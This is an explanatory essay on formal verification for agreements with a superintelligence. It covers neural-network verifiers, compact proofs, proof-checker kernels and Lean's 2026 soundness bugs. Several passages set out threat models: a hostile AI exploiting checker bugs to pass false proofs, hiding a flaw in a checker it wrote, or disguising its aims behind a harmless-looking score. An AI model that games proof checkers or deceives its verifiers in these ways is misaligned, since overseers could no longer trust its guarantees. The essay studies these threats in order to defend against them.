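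At the Kepler project's pace, 13 million lines would have taken more than 500 work-years. The comparison is rough, because AI-written proofs can be wordy. About 2.5 million of the Fermat lines were generated boilerplate, by Anthropic's count, and people later cut the 24-dimensional proof to about 200,000 lines. The saving in money is less certain than the saving in time. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says he received £1 million for five years' work on a formal proof of the theorem, and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. But smaller results are already affordable. With three personal Claude subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to get a formal proof that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

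The Fermat agents' early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that tracked which statements depended on which, so that each agent could pick a manageable piece. Dividing a proof helps because it greatly shrinks the search, as Tegmark and Omohundro explained in 2023. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ candidates (about a trillion) for a proof of a certain length. If the prover can split the task into two halves with 2²⁰ candidates each, it has to search only about two million.

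Splitting a proof requires knowing which intermediate results to prove. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a published account of Andrew Wiles's argument supplied the main steps. Programmers supply a similar outline for ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro note that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and that they divide large programs into functions with separate jobs. A prover can turn the programmer's argument into formal steps.

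### Weights without explanations

A trained network has no such argument to start from. Its developers choose how the layers are arranged, but an automatic procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. The result may be billions of numbers, with no function names, comments or other record of what any of them is for. Two networks can also perform equally well with very different weights, so an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

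A better prover might find the missing steps, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without an earlier proof to follow. But that proof fits in 17 million lines, and a true statement about a network may have no proof of a practical length. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect provers to overcome this. They predict that powerful provable systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

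Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Some prove less about the network, some work out how it operates before attempting a proof, and some replace it with ordinary code. Others prove something about what surrounds the network or about its individual actions, rather than about the network itself.

### Proving bounds on the outputs

The most developed method treats the network as arithmetic and calculates limits on what it can output. This tiny network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and one output y:

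```
a = max(0, 2x − 1)
b = max(0, 1 − 2x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. Because x is between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x are between −1 and 1, so a and b are each between 0 and 1. Adding the limits shows only that y is at most 2, which isn't enough. The estimate is too high because a and b can't both be 1. The verifier can fix this by splitting the inputs at x = 0.5. Since a is 0 below that point and b is 0 above it, y is at most 1 on each side, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

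Each unit that contains a "max" may require splitting the proof into two cases, so a network with n such units could need 2ⁿ cases. Practical verifiers use tighter estimates and split only where they have to. Many are sound but incomplete, meaning they never wrongly report that a property holds but sometimes can't reach an answer.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the others. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. These examples give an idea of the sizes and properties involved:

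| Network | Number of weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot obeys a rule throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

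The competition set only 18 problems for the largest network, and some of them let just one pixel change. The transformers are closer in design to modern language models, but their makers reduced the number of layers to make them verifiable.

Even moderately sized networks can take a long time to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, including 14% of the problems for one network. Accuracy also suffers. One of the six networks labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% that the label was right and would stay the same if pixel values changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

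Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can't look inside the model may have to try every input, which becomes impractical at even modest lengths. The paper recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a simple formal description. A command with fixed wording and a few blanks to fill in would qualify, but open conversation would not.

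In one set of problems in the competition, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network, with only about 4,000 weights, classifies the list. The proof covers only the second network. In one version, that network has to recognise when users are asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a question and tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right classification. If the language model places another rewording outside the box, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be classified correctly.

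A proof-carrying scheme would also need proofs that a separate checker could test, because a verifier's verdict can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of these were false alarms, which would do a treaty no harm. But one entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after testing samples, a kind of result its author describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues call that requirement a longer-term goal, although researchers have begun to build tools that produce such proofs.

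This method could support terms about a small component with a few measurable inputs, such as a promise that a network controlling a cooling system never outputs a command for more than a certain flow. It gives no information about the network's aims, because two networks trained for opposite purposes could stay within the same limits.

### Compact proofs from an explanation

Understanding how a network reaches its answers can help people shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a single-layer transformer that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

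The network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it. The parts of the network that depend on the order of the numbers hardly matter. This explanation held for all 151 versions of the network.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a proof can consist of testing each one. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to reduce the number of tests. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design must get an input such as 10, 20, 50, 30 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These contain only the original's largest number (50), its last number (30) and at most one of its other numbers, as in 10, 10, 50, 30, so there are far fewer of them. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and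 assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Method | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Going from the second to the third saves much less computation and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

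The main cause is that small errors build up in the proof. Part of the network multiplies several matrices (tables of weights), and each is close to a much simpler one. Without an explanation of how the leftover differences combine, the prover has to assume the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, the difficulty would grow with every layer, and a more skilful prover couldn't remove it. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens, but a treaty based on such estimates would no longer have a proof.

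The guarantee is also an average over random inputs. At 99.92% accuracy, the network still gets about 13,000 of the 17 million inputs wrong, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. That may be acceptable when nobody is choosing the inputs. But in the data-centre agreement, a hostile system could behave well on almost every input and break the term on one that its allies know to send.

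*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that at least two further papers had used compact proofs by 2025, and it values the method mainly as a test of explanations. An accurate, simple explanation should produce a tight guarantee and a short proof, so a poor result suggests that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues the related goal of extending findings about a single input to a limited range of inputs around it.

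In principle, a compact proof could put an upper bound on how often a network breaks any rule that the parties can write as a formula, for a stated mix of inputs. The explanation behind the proof might also reveal something about the network's aims, if researchers could identify the part that represents a goal. But the theorem covers only how often the network correctly finds the largest of four numbers, a task that doesn't require a worrying goal.

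### Turning the network into ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer to discard the neural network after training. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well. A small change to the weights produces a small change in the errors, so a computer can improve the weights step by step. Ordinary code can't be improved gradually in this way. Once trained, however, the network is only one way of running the method it has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that if someone can extract that method and write it as ordinary software, the software will run at least as efficiently and be much easier to verify.

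Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to extract what a neural network has learned. The AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of gravity instead of relying on a feel for how things fall. They worry that this may require an AI that already has human-level general intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and reconstruct its method. As a test, they suggest training a network to sort lists and then asking the second AI to recover a sorting algorithm from the weights alone.

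If the extracted code replaces the network, it doesn't have to match the network perfectly. The safety proof is only about the code, so a mistake in extraction makes the system less useful without making the proof false. This avoids much of the difficulty with compact proofs, which have to account for everything the real network does.

But extracting the network's method as code helps only if the code has a structure that a prover can use, such as separate functions with clear jobs. A program that multiplies the network's matrices in the same order is also ordinary code, and it is as hard to verify as the network. Extraction seems likely to find a usable structure for sorting, but the method for judging whether a joke will offend somebody may consist of millions of small associations that no short program can capture.

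These methods have been demonstrated only on small networks. Gross and colleagues mention a project that automatically extracted programs from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The internal state of those networks consisted of just two numbers, and Gross and colleagues describe their own one-layer transformers as significantly larger. By contrast, AI has become good at writing new programs with proofs, so for a task with a clear specification, it may be easier to have AI write such a program than to use a network at all.

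If extraction worked for a powerful system, the extracted program could support any term that people can prove about normal software, including the byte cap and the ban on unapproved code changes. It could also expose some aims, because it might contain an explicit score that it tries to increase. People could then read the score or prove that certain things never affect it. However, a hostile system writing its own replacement would have strong reason to include a harmless-looking score and let something else drive the replacement's behaviour, so the parties would still need to formally define what counts as an aim.

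### Leaving the network unproved

Engineers can prove that the software around the network satisfies the agreed term whatever the network outputs, without proving anything about the network itself. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to limits on what an AI agent can do to outside systems, but not to truthfulness or deception. The approach reveals nothing about the agent's aims.

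In a related proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) suggests that an AI agent attach a certificate to each requested action, such as making a payment, installing code or sending a message, to show that the action obeys an agreed policy. The receiver rejects any action without a valid certificate and doesn't need to know how the agent works, so the agent can be a neural network of any size.

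The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is zero only if they are equal. "A and B" becomes a sum, which is zero only if both terms are zero, since neither can be negative. "A or B" becomes a product, which is zero if either one is. A range check gives 0 if a number is within the permitted range and 1 if it isn't.

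Applied to the byte cap, let s be the number of bytes sent so far, m the length of the next message and r the allowance left afterwards. The policy is that s + m + r equals 1,000,000 and r is not negative:

```
(s + m + r − 1,000,000)² + c

where c is 0 if r ≥ 0, and 1 if not
```

The agent has to show that some r makes the whole expression zero. If it has sent 999,000 bytes and wants to send 500 more, r = 500 works. If it wants to send 2,000 more, the square is zero only when r is −1,000, but then c is 1 and the whole expression is not zero. No value of r works, so the agent cannot produce an honest certificate.

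Here the receiver could easily do the sum itself. For a complicated policy, the agent would instead supply a *succinct cryptographic proof*, a short piece of data that convinces the receiver that suitable values exist, so the receiver doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The proof can also keep those values secret. A complete certificate includes this proof and identifies the policy, the proposed action, the public facts about that action and the approved settings for the check.

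Gabbay demonstrates the translation into arithmetic on small examples, such as calculating powers. To certify that 2² = 4 in that scheme, the agent must also supply the steps 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, and the check fails if a step is missing, even if the answer is right. The paper does not measure how long it would take to produce a certificate for a realistic policy, and lists this among its open questions.

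Certificates work well for terms that a receiver can judge one action at a time, such as using only permitted channels or getting approval before a code change. For the byte cap, the receiver must keep the running total itself or get it from another reliable source. Certificates can block forbidden actions, but they can't make a system do something it has promised, such as answer an inspector or halt. A certificate alone also doesn't show that a message is independent of a secret file, because that requires comparing runs. The policy would have to require evidence that the system computed the message only from public inputs.

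A series of valid certificates also does not show what the system is trying to achieve. The system could send a thousand permitted messages as part of a plan the parties would have forbidden if they had known about it.

A cryptographic proof is also weaker than the formal proofs in the rest of the scheme, because a false claim has a small chance of passing and the method's security depends on cryptographic assumptions. A superintelligence that broke those assumptions might be able to forge certificates.

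The parties would also have to trust the compiler that turns the policy into arithmetic. If a bug left out the range check in the byte-cap example, the agent could set r to −1,000 and get a valid certificate for the 2,000-byte message.

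## Building a proof checker that people can inspect

People have to trust the program that checks a proof, however the system found it. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began designing Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to translate and check a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*. The checking program could be simple because it only had to check proofs that people had already written.

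In 1997 the logician Henk Barendregt turned this into a standard, which he named the *de Bruijn criterion*. In a passage quoted in pqnelson's *On Kernel Size*, he wrote that proofs should be public and in such a form that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify them", and that people should be able to verify the checker's own code "by hand". The criterion suits parties who don't trust each other. Lawrence Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that somebody who completely distrusts a proof can write a checker for it and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

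### How a kernel checks a proof

A *proof object* is a complete proof that uses only the basic rules of a logic. The *kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that checks proof objects. In Lean and Automath, a proof object is an expression, or *term*, and the statement it proves is the term's *type*.

Suppose that "n is odd" means that there is a number k with n = 2 × k + 1. In slightly simplified notation, this term proves that 3 is odd:

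```
⟨1, refl 3⟩  :  odd 3
```

The colon means "has the type". The term is a pair, made up of the number 1 and `refl 3`, which is the basic proof that 3 = 3. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. A proof that some k exists must be a pair, consisting of a number and a proof that the number works. The term is a pair.
2. The first part, 1, is a number.
3. With 1 in place of k, the second part must prove that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
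4. The second part has the type 3 = 3. Since 2 × 1 + 1 comes to 3, the two types match, and the kernel accepts the term.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses 2 instead of 1 to show how a proof fails. The second part would then have to prove that 3 = 5, so Lean rejects the proof.

A proof about every case is a function. Suppose that `cap` proves that a program obeys the byte cap at every step:

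```
cap    :  for every step i, sent(i) ≤ 1,000,000
cap 7  :  sent(7) ≤ 1,000,000
```

`cap` takes any step and returns a proof for it. The kernel checks the function once, treating i as an unknown number, instead of trying each step. A proof of "if A then B" is also a function, which takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check a use of it, the kernel only has to confirm that the input has type A.

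People and AI systems usually write a script of instructions, such as "use induction, then simplify", and Lean turns it into one of these terms. The kernel checks only the term, so nobody has to trust the script or the software that ran it.

### Small checkers and long proofs

How much code people would have to inspect depends mainly on the logic:

| Checker | Language | Approximate lines |
|---|---|---|
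| A checker for Metamath | Python | 350 |
| HOL Light's kernel | OCaml | 400 |
| Appel's checker | C | 800 |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Several thousand |

Metamath is a proof language with almost no built-in logic. Its checker takes an earlier theorem, substitutes expressions for its variables, and tests whether the result matches the next step. The Python checker can check Metamath's library of about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. HOL Light has ten basic rules. Lean's kernel is longer because its logic has built-in support for many kinds of data and for arithmetic.

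A short program can still have bugs. Assuming 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, pqnelson estimates that a program can have at most 441 lines and still be a candidate for "bug free". That limit is generous, because at the same rate a 441-line program would contain about nine bugs on average and have less than a one in 7,000 chance of containing none. A 34-line program would have only about a 50% chance. Code that experts have studied for years should have far fewer bugs, but its length alone doesn't show that it is correct.

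Simple checkers also need longer proofs. One example is a proof that the factors Weis published multiply to RSA-896. In the notation where SS0 means two, writing RSA-896 would take more S's than there are atoms in the observable universe. With ordinary digits, multiplying the two 135-digit factors by the school method takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications, and the proof object would have to justify every one. A kernel with built-in multiplication can do the calculation in one step, but then the multiplication code is part of the trusted base.

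A 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation argues for the built-in approach. It says that recording a calculation as a long chain of equations is a design error, because someone checking a calculation should redo it, not read through the original working. Redoing calculations keeps proofs short, but it can give supposedly independent checkers a common weakness. *Flyspecking Flyspeck* (Chow, 2025) points out that an auditor might be tempted to use the same version of GMP as the original software. GMP is a popular library for arithmetic with large numbers, and a bug in it could then cause errors in both the audit and the original software.

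Built-in calculation also makes checking times hard to predict. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests checkers for Lean proofs, includes one 111-kilobyte proof that takes the official kernel 14 seconds to check. Another checker, nano-lean, takes about a thousandth of a second. The faster checker must be avoiding work, and people would have to verify that its shortcuts are sound. The parties to a treaty could choose the slower program because they may need to check only a few proofs a year, whereas mathematicians want an answer while they work.

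### Checking without keeping the proof

Proof objects were already a problem in 1972, when Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford ran out of memory because it stored every proof in full on a computer with little more than a megabyte. Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to check each step and then discard it. The computer scientist Mike Gordon, quoted in Paulson's 2022 post, compared this to a lecturer erasing the early parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the rest.

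In this *LCF design*, a theorem is a special kind of value that only a protected part of the program can create. For the toy system in which six is even, the protected part would contain two functions:

```
start()   returns the theorem  even 0
next(t)   takes a theorem  even x  and returns  even SSx
```

Calling `next(next(next(start())))` produces the theorem `even SSSSSS0`. Other parts of the program can call these functions in any order but can't create a theorem any other way. If code tries to create the theorem `even SSS0` directly, the programming language won't run it. At the end, the computer holds the theorem but no record of the calls that produced it.

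HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all use this design. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the design, too, lets untrusted software search for proofs. But it gives a sceptic nothing to check separately, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel that did the work and the programming language that protects it.

### Are stored proofs dead weight?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the LCF design is safer. In July 2026, a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

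He also argues that the systems with proof objects put too much in their kernels. The Lean bug reportedly involved nested data types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has rules for these. In Isabelle, programmers define such types using a few basic principles and prove that they behave as intended. This is tedious, but a mistake can't create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 for people whose main concern is soundness, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

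Two days later, de Moura (2026) answered part of this case in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, without mentioning Paulson. An attacker can bypass Lean's normal software by writing a compiled proof file directly or tampering with the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process, and de Moura calls this isolation "one of the main advantages of proof terms". He also notes that the Collatz fake needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was reported. When researchers then used a specialised AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one they found.

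That last result partly answers Paulson's complaint about the record. The researchers were looking for bugs on purpose, so nanoda was not catching false theorems that anyone had believed, but a hostile superintelligence would also be looking for bugs.

Isolation matters more in a treaty than in mathematics, because the main worry in an agreement with a superintelligence is deliberate tampering with the software. If the receiver used an LCF system in the ordinary way, the superintelligence would send a script that the receiver would have to run in the same program as the kernel. With a proof object, the receiver only reads data. In his 2022 post, Paulson considered a dishonest contractor who tampers with the software that displays formulas, and thought that designing a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia".

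Paulson's objection to large kernels is stronger, but it isn't really an objection to storing proofs, since Metamath and Appel's system both store them and have tiny checkers. The parties could combine a small logic of the kind Paulson prefers with proofs that anyone can recheck. Some Isabelle developers want something similar. Makarius, for example, has asked for an independently written checker for higher-order logic (HOL), the logic behind HOL Light, HOL4 and most work in Isabelle. He would like it to use a different programming language from Isabelle's.

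Memory remains a problem for stored proofs. Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes when exported for outside checkers, and de Moura concedes that the current export method does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Proving that the checker is correct

An independent checker helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistakes, so researchers have also tried to prove that a checker never accepts a bad proof. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, trace this work back to John Harrison, who used HOL to verify an implementation of a HOL kernel. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later produced a HOL kernel with a proof that extends down to the machine code, which is important because a compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the "ultimate" choice for soundness.

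Nipkow and Roßkopf formally defined Isabelle's basic logic and wrote a separate checker for its proof terms, rather than verifying Isabelle's existing kernel. That kernel is complicated, and its developers have optimised it for speed, partly by letting it do several things at once, which once made it unsound. Nipkow and Roßkopf proved that whatever their checker accepts follows from the logic's rules, but not that the rules are consistent. The checker was slow, and in 2021 it could handle only collections of proofs of moderate size.

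### Lean's verified kernels

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes two attempts to do better for Lean. Breitner first asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. Whenever it found that a term had a certain type, it would also prove that the set representing the term was a member of the set representing the type. People could then rely on an accepted proof without trusting the checker as a whole. The program checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave up on it.

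The second attempt, con-leche, uses one general proof about the checker instead of a separate justification for every step. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean began shipping con-leche in October 2026.

In such a model, each type stands for a set, and a term of that type stands for a member of the set. The type `False`, Lean's standard false statement, stands for the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to stand for a member of a set that has none. If the theorem is right, con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of `False` or a pair of contradictory results.

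Unlike the Isabelle checker, con-leche is fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In the arena's results from late November, it accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs and rejected none of the 150 valid ones, although it declined to judge nine of them. Declining is a safe way to fail because a treaty can count it as a rejection.

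When Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the people checking it used con-leche. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Readers therefore had no paper to consult if the checkers were wrong.

The proof about con-leche depends on several things it doesn't establish:

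- The set theory that supplies the model is consistent.
- Lean's official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche.
- The Lean compiler translates con-leche correctly into machine code.
- Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory, text and large numbers, works properly while con-leche runs.

Bugs in a proof checker's runtime are a real risk, even when the kernel's logic is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such bug in the part of Lean's runtime that extracts pieces of text. It let a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with Lean's marks of approval.

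Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's method. Con-ron has a different compiler and runtime, so de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect both. Running both doesn't help with the first two assumptions, though, because con-ron relies on con-leche's theorem. Con-ron also adds the assumption that Aeneas correctly describes what Rust programs do.

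### Why one assumption always remains

Nobody can remove the assumption about set theory by proving more. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any consistent system of rules that a machine can check and that includes basic arithmetic. Such a system cannot prove its own consistency. For a system T, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in T".
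2. If T proved G, then T could also check that proof and conclude that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G. By step 2, T would then be inconsistent.

The proof about con-leche is in Lean's logic and concerns the consistency of what a Lean checker accepts, so it has to assume something that Lean can't prove. It follows Mario Carneiro's model of Lean's logic. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* refers to an earlier proof that Lean is consistent if a certain extension of ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, is consistent. The extension adds *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC's usual operations can't produce them from smaller sets.

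Hales offers some reassurance about this. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Someone who trusts ordinary set theory therefore has to accept only a little more to trust Lean. But the extended theory can't prove its own consistency either. A still stronger theory could prove the extended theory consistent, but then people would have to trust the stronger one.

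A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent. People believe ZFC is consistent partly because mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction.

The parties can also assume less. Harrison used HOL Light to prove that HOL Light's own logic is consistent without the axiom that infinite sets exist. To cover the whole logic, he had to add a stronger axiom about infinity. Most proofs about programs don't need assumptions as strong as an inaccessible cardinal, so a treaty could specify a weaker logic than Lean's. Some proofs would then be longer, and a few results might become unprovable.

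If a logic is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, any safety property it proves about a program is true. Suppose a program will exceed its cap of one million bytes sent at step 5,000. Tracing those 5,000 steps gives a proof in the logic that the program exceeds the cap. If the logic also had a proof that the program never exceeds the cap, it would be inconsistent.

The same argument doesn't work for a promise that something will eventually happen. If ZFC is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that ZFC contains a contradiction. Yet the new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one, when it will actually search forever. A consistent logic could similarly prove that a system will answer an inspector "eventually" even if it never does. This is another reason to put a deadline in the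 treaty term.

### When an AI writes the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may not write the proof checker would disqualify con-leche. The Lean manual advises people to treat any AI-written program or proof that nobody has reviewed as if it were malicious. If the superintelligence or a closely related model wrote the checker, a treaty party could object that the model could hide a flaw in it to let one particular false proof pass.

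The proof about con-leche answers much of this objection. If the theorem means what people think it means, and if the official kernel was right to accept its proof, then con-leche has no such flaw in its method, whatever its author intended. Instead of reading con-leche's code, people have to read the theorem, including its definitions of what con-leche accepts and what counts as a model, and check that the compiled program is the one the theorem is about.

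This approach still depends on the official kernel. A hostile AI that knew of an undisclosed bug in it could use the bug to "prove" that a dishonest checker was sound. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. That is encouraging about current systems, but parties negotiating with a superintelligence couldn't assume it would behave the same way.

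A better safeguard is to check con-leche's proof with kernels by other authors, which is possible because anyone can copy the proof. One of the arena's test files, a 669-megabyte file named after con-leche, appears to contain it. The official kernel, nanoda and most of the 36 checkers in the arena accept this file. The checkers are written in languages as different as C++, Haskell and Fortran. But several belong to the same families, and some are AI translations of con-leche itself, so there are fewer independent checks than the number suggests.

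The parties could go further by writing a simple checker themselves before the superintelligence joins the negotiations. Each party's own experts would read every line. The checker could be far too slow for everyday use, because its main job would be to check the proof about a faster checker once, even if that took weeks. The superintelligence could even write the faster checker. This would restore most of the de Bruijn criterion, since people would again be relying on a program they could verify by hand. They would still have to read the theorem about the faster checker and trust its compiler.

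Lean's logic may be too complicated for a checker that people can read in full. The most readable checkers, such as the one for Metamath, can't check Lean proofs, so somebody would have to translate the proof about con-leche into a simpler logic. Breitner's abandoned first checker was an attempt at this kind of translation. His work on it produced a tool that builds all of Lean's data types, including the nested ones, from five basic types and proves that they follow the usual rules. Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels. Both efforts could make it easier to write a readable checker.

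## Checking a proof written by a more capable adversary

Most proof checkers were written to catch honest mistakes. A mathematician's mistake is very unlikely to fall exactly where the checker has a bug. But a hostile prover can read the checker's code, find a bug and write a proof whose only errors are ones the bug lets through, and in July 2026 Lean's users saw how this could work.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

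The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, despite extensive testing.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained none of the placeholders that mark unfinished steps. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, from which Lean can derive any statement, and reported a bug. De Moura writes that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. They released a corrected version the same day.

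The bug was in the kernel's rules for nested data types. The kernel handles such a type by building a simpler one from it, and in some cases it discarded part of the original definition before checking it, so it could accept a definition containing a meaningless expression. Lean's ordinary software would have detected the expression, but a prover can bypass that software and send a definition straight to the kernel.

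Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a bug unrelated to Lean's. That version failed to check a name in expressions that extract one component from a piece of data. Kumar's proof hid such an expression in the part of the definition that Lean's kernel did not check.

Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, would have been less help because its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's and included the kernel's bug.

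Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had only just become strong enough to find such bugs. A superintelligence could read every public bug report, so if the receiver installs an update a week late, the superintelligence has an extra week to exploit a reported bug.

The false disproof was also unusually conspicuous, since experts are likely to look for a flaw in any claimed refutation of a famous conjecture. A false proof that a program stays under its byte cap would attract much less suspicion because the parties would be expecting such a proof.

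### More bugs, and who was looking for them

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a release that fixed another kernel bug three days before Kumar's proof appeared. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug was harmless to anyone using comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator confirms that a submission proves the right theorem and has the kernel check an exported copy of the proof separately from the author's code. The Collatz bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

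After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes. Three fixed definite soundness bugs and a fourth fixed a possible one, according to *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes of 10 August. Only one of the six bugs could have let a false proof past comparator, and only if nobody ran a second checker such as nanoda, which caught all six. De Moura published another postmortem, about the bug hunt, on 24 August. By October, Lean's developers had added four outside kernels to the standard release and a command that runs them all.

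Breitner recalls that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's checkers for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. This led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent given a hard theorem might secretly exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, only "publicity stunts" in which somebody made it look that way.

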